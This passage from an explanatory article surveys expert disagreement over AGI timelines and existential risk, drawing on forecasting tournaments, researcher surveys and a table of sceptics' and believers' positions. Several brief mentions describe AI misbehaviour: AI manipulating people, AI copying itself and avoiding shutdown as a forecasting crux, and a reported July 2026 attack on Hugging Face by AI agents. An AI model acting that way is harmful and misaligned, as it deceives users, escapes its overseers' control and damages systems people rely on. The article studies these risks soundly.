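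Field reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually and that countermeasures have always followed new technology. He says that if an AI tries to manipulate people, for instance, their own AI assistants will block it, as spam filters block spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, with no second chance after a mistake.

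Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. According to the models, they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether having many well-behaved AIs could make it possible to recover from a serious failure, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody survives. None of these questions depends on whether the term "AGI" describes anything well.

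Koçak and colleagues see a split between "design" and "emergence" across all the guests. The most common pessimistic argument, from 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence will pursue goals that leave no place for people. Ten optimists see no credible route to superintelligence soon, and others argue that AI lacks dangerous drives because it was designed rather than evolved. The split resembles Field's division between tools and agents, although the two studies used different people and very different methods.

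The results depend heavily on the models' judgement, since three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later comparison of opposing arguments. Podcast guests are also an unusual group of experts. Guests who agree that extinction is bad may still have disagreements about values that never come up on a podcast, such as how large a risk is worth taking for cures and wealth.

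Definitions account for only about 4% of the roots of disagreement on existential risk, even though people argue a lot about what "AGI" means. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the models may have missed some conflicts over definitions. But LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagreed about much that did not depend on the term's definition.

### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, examining the evidence together might bring them closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, as described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters",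 people with an excellent record of predicting events, and two were experts in the field.

For eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and by video, and wrote forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
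| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups hardly changed their forecasts, and many of the people who did gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this well, because each group could summarise the other's case.

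The third row of the table matters most for the dispute about AGI. An AI that met its standard would count as AGI under many definitions, and the sceptics were as confident as the concerned group that AI would meet it this century. But they expected four more centuries before AI replaced people as the main force in the world. The sceptics' doubts were about what would follow from AGI, so a survey that asked only when AGI would arrive would have found almost no disagreement between the groups.

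The institute also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap. Sceptics generally said that a demonstration would persuade them more than a theory would. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a real demonstration of harmful behaviour, though not of an AI copying itself. Asking the same 22 people again would be an easy and interesting way to test the sceptics' claim.

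The two groups' forecasts began from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as people did with many large mammals. It also put more trust in long theoretical arguments. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that relying on such arguments was unavoidable, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why history is a bad guide. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, however good the reason for making them. I think both are right, so a long argument needs to be checked against events as early as possible.

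So far, neither side's forecasts have been clearly more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked forecasts from an earlier, larger tournament on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what high scores will lead to.

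### How the wording changes the date

The best-known forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It asks them about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

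Researchers have repeatedly predicted a much later date for full automation than for high-level machine intelligence. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job, and full automation should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. The figures below combine data from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

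| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| Late 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. "Every task" may make people think of a list of exercises, while "every occupation" may make them think of a surgeon or a judge with all the responsibilities of the post. But both questions are about what machines could do, not what society would allow. The AI Impacts analysis *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers from 2023 and quoting a range. Combined this way, the answers give a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Quoting a range is more honest than quoting a single year, but the combined forecast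 averages two answers that can't both be right.

The change over time is harder to dismiss as an effect of wording, because AI Impacts kept the questions very similar. In 2016 the expected date for every task was 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024 it was 2042, 18 years away. The date had moved 19 years earlier in eight years, contrary to AGI's reputation for always staying the same distance in the future.

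The latest survey has other limits. AI Impacts published it in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the models in the current dispute existed. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from.

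The same survey asked about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to Portfolio, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. These figures look much closer to the concerned group's 20% than to the sceptics' 0.12%, but the two groups answered a different question, and people find small probabilities hard to express. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) mentions an earlier survey on existential risk in which changing the wording changed the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000.

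Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, avoids some of this by listing tests for each question. It has one question about "weakly general" AI and another, with harder tests, about the first general AI system. In late July 2026, it forecast August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the system that passes the harder tests. Journalists could report either date as the forecast for AGI. The tests let people check afterwards who was right, although those who reject the tests will not accept the result.

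### Whether scaling would be enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers in early 2025. More than three quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches", the method most companies were using, was unlikely to produce AGI, according to Barfield. LeCun had told the news agency AFP much the same a month before.

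Models have improved a great deal since then, and GPT-6 Astra now does well at unfamiliar games its predecessors failed at. This doesn't show that the three quarters were wrong, because companies have trained models to reason at length and given them ways to keep notes on long tasks, as well as using more computing power. If such a system eventually counts as AGI, believers and sceptics will still disagree about whether scaling or new ideas produced it. The AAAI question can't settle that argument, because "current approaches" could mean neural networks in general or the exact methods of 2025.

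A newer poll suggests that opinion is more divided, though it isn't a repeat of the AAAI survey. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be enough.

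Some of the researchers who thought AGI needs a breakthrough also thought it was close or already here. In the same poll, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These add up to 66%, so at least 18% of the researchers must think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is less than about five years away. Some may expect the breakthrough soon, and others may think it has already happened. For superintelligence, the share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The poll had only 103 respondents, so a difference of a few points in any of these figures means little.

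Experts can also disagree widely on a question with a clear answer. The 2026 review of forecasting methods cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, the more doubtful experts will have been much too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics, but people will still disagree about what that implies for AGI.

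### Where the best-known sceptics and believers stand

A survey about when AGI will arrive needs a definition of AGI, which leaves little room for anyone who thinks the idea makes no sense. Gopnik, for instance, could not sensibly answer most of the questions above. Newspapers tend to group her with LeCun and Marcus as sceptics, although the three have different doubts and different evidence would count against each of them.

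| Who | Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Defends the concept and denies that AGI has arrived | One system that succeeds at very different, unfamiliar tasks and knows when it is unsure |
| Yann LeCun | Rejects the term but expects machines to surpass people eventually, though not by scaling LLMs | An LLM that learns to act in the physical world as an animal does |
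| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Doubt that AGI will be a recognisable milestone or change the economy quickly | A sudden economic change that follows one advance in capability |
| Timnit Gebru | Rejects AGI as a goal, because of its origins and because nobody can properly test a system without a defined purpose | No benchmark score; a reliable way to test such systems would answer part of it |
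| Alison Gopnik | Denies that general intelligence exists | Proof that one underlying ability produces the others |
| Demis Hassabis | Defends the concept and expects AGI in five to ten years | A long period without progress on what he says is missing, such as creativity |
| Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues | Defend the concept and say that AGI is already here | Failures at ordinary tasks that no competent person would make |

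Marcus is closer to Hassabis than to Gopnik, since both men think general intelligence is real and that no machine has it yet. Marcus and Chen could in principle settle their disagreement by agreeing on a set of tests. Test results could refute LeCun's prediction about LLMs but not his objection to the term "AGI", and people who quote him often fail to say which they mean. Gebru could accept every forecast in this section and still think that nobody should be trying to build AGI.
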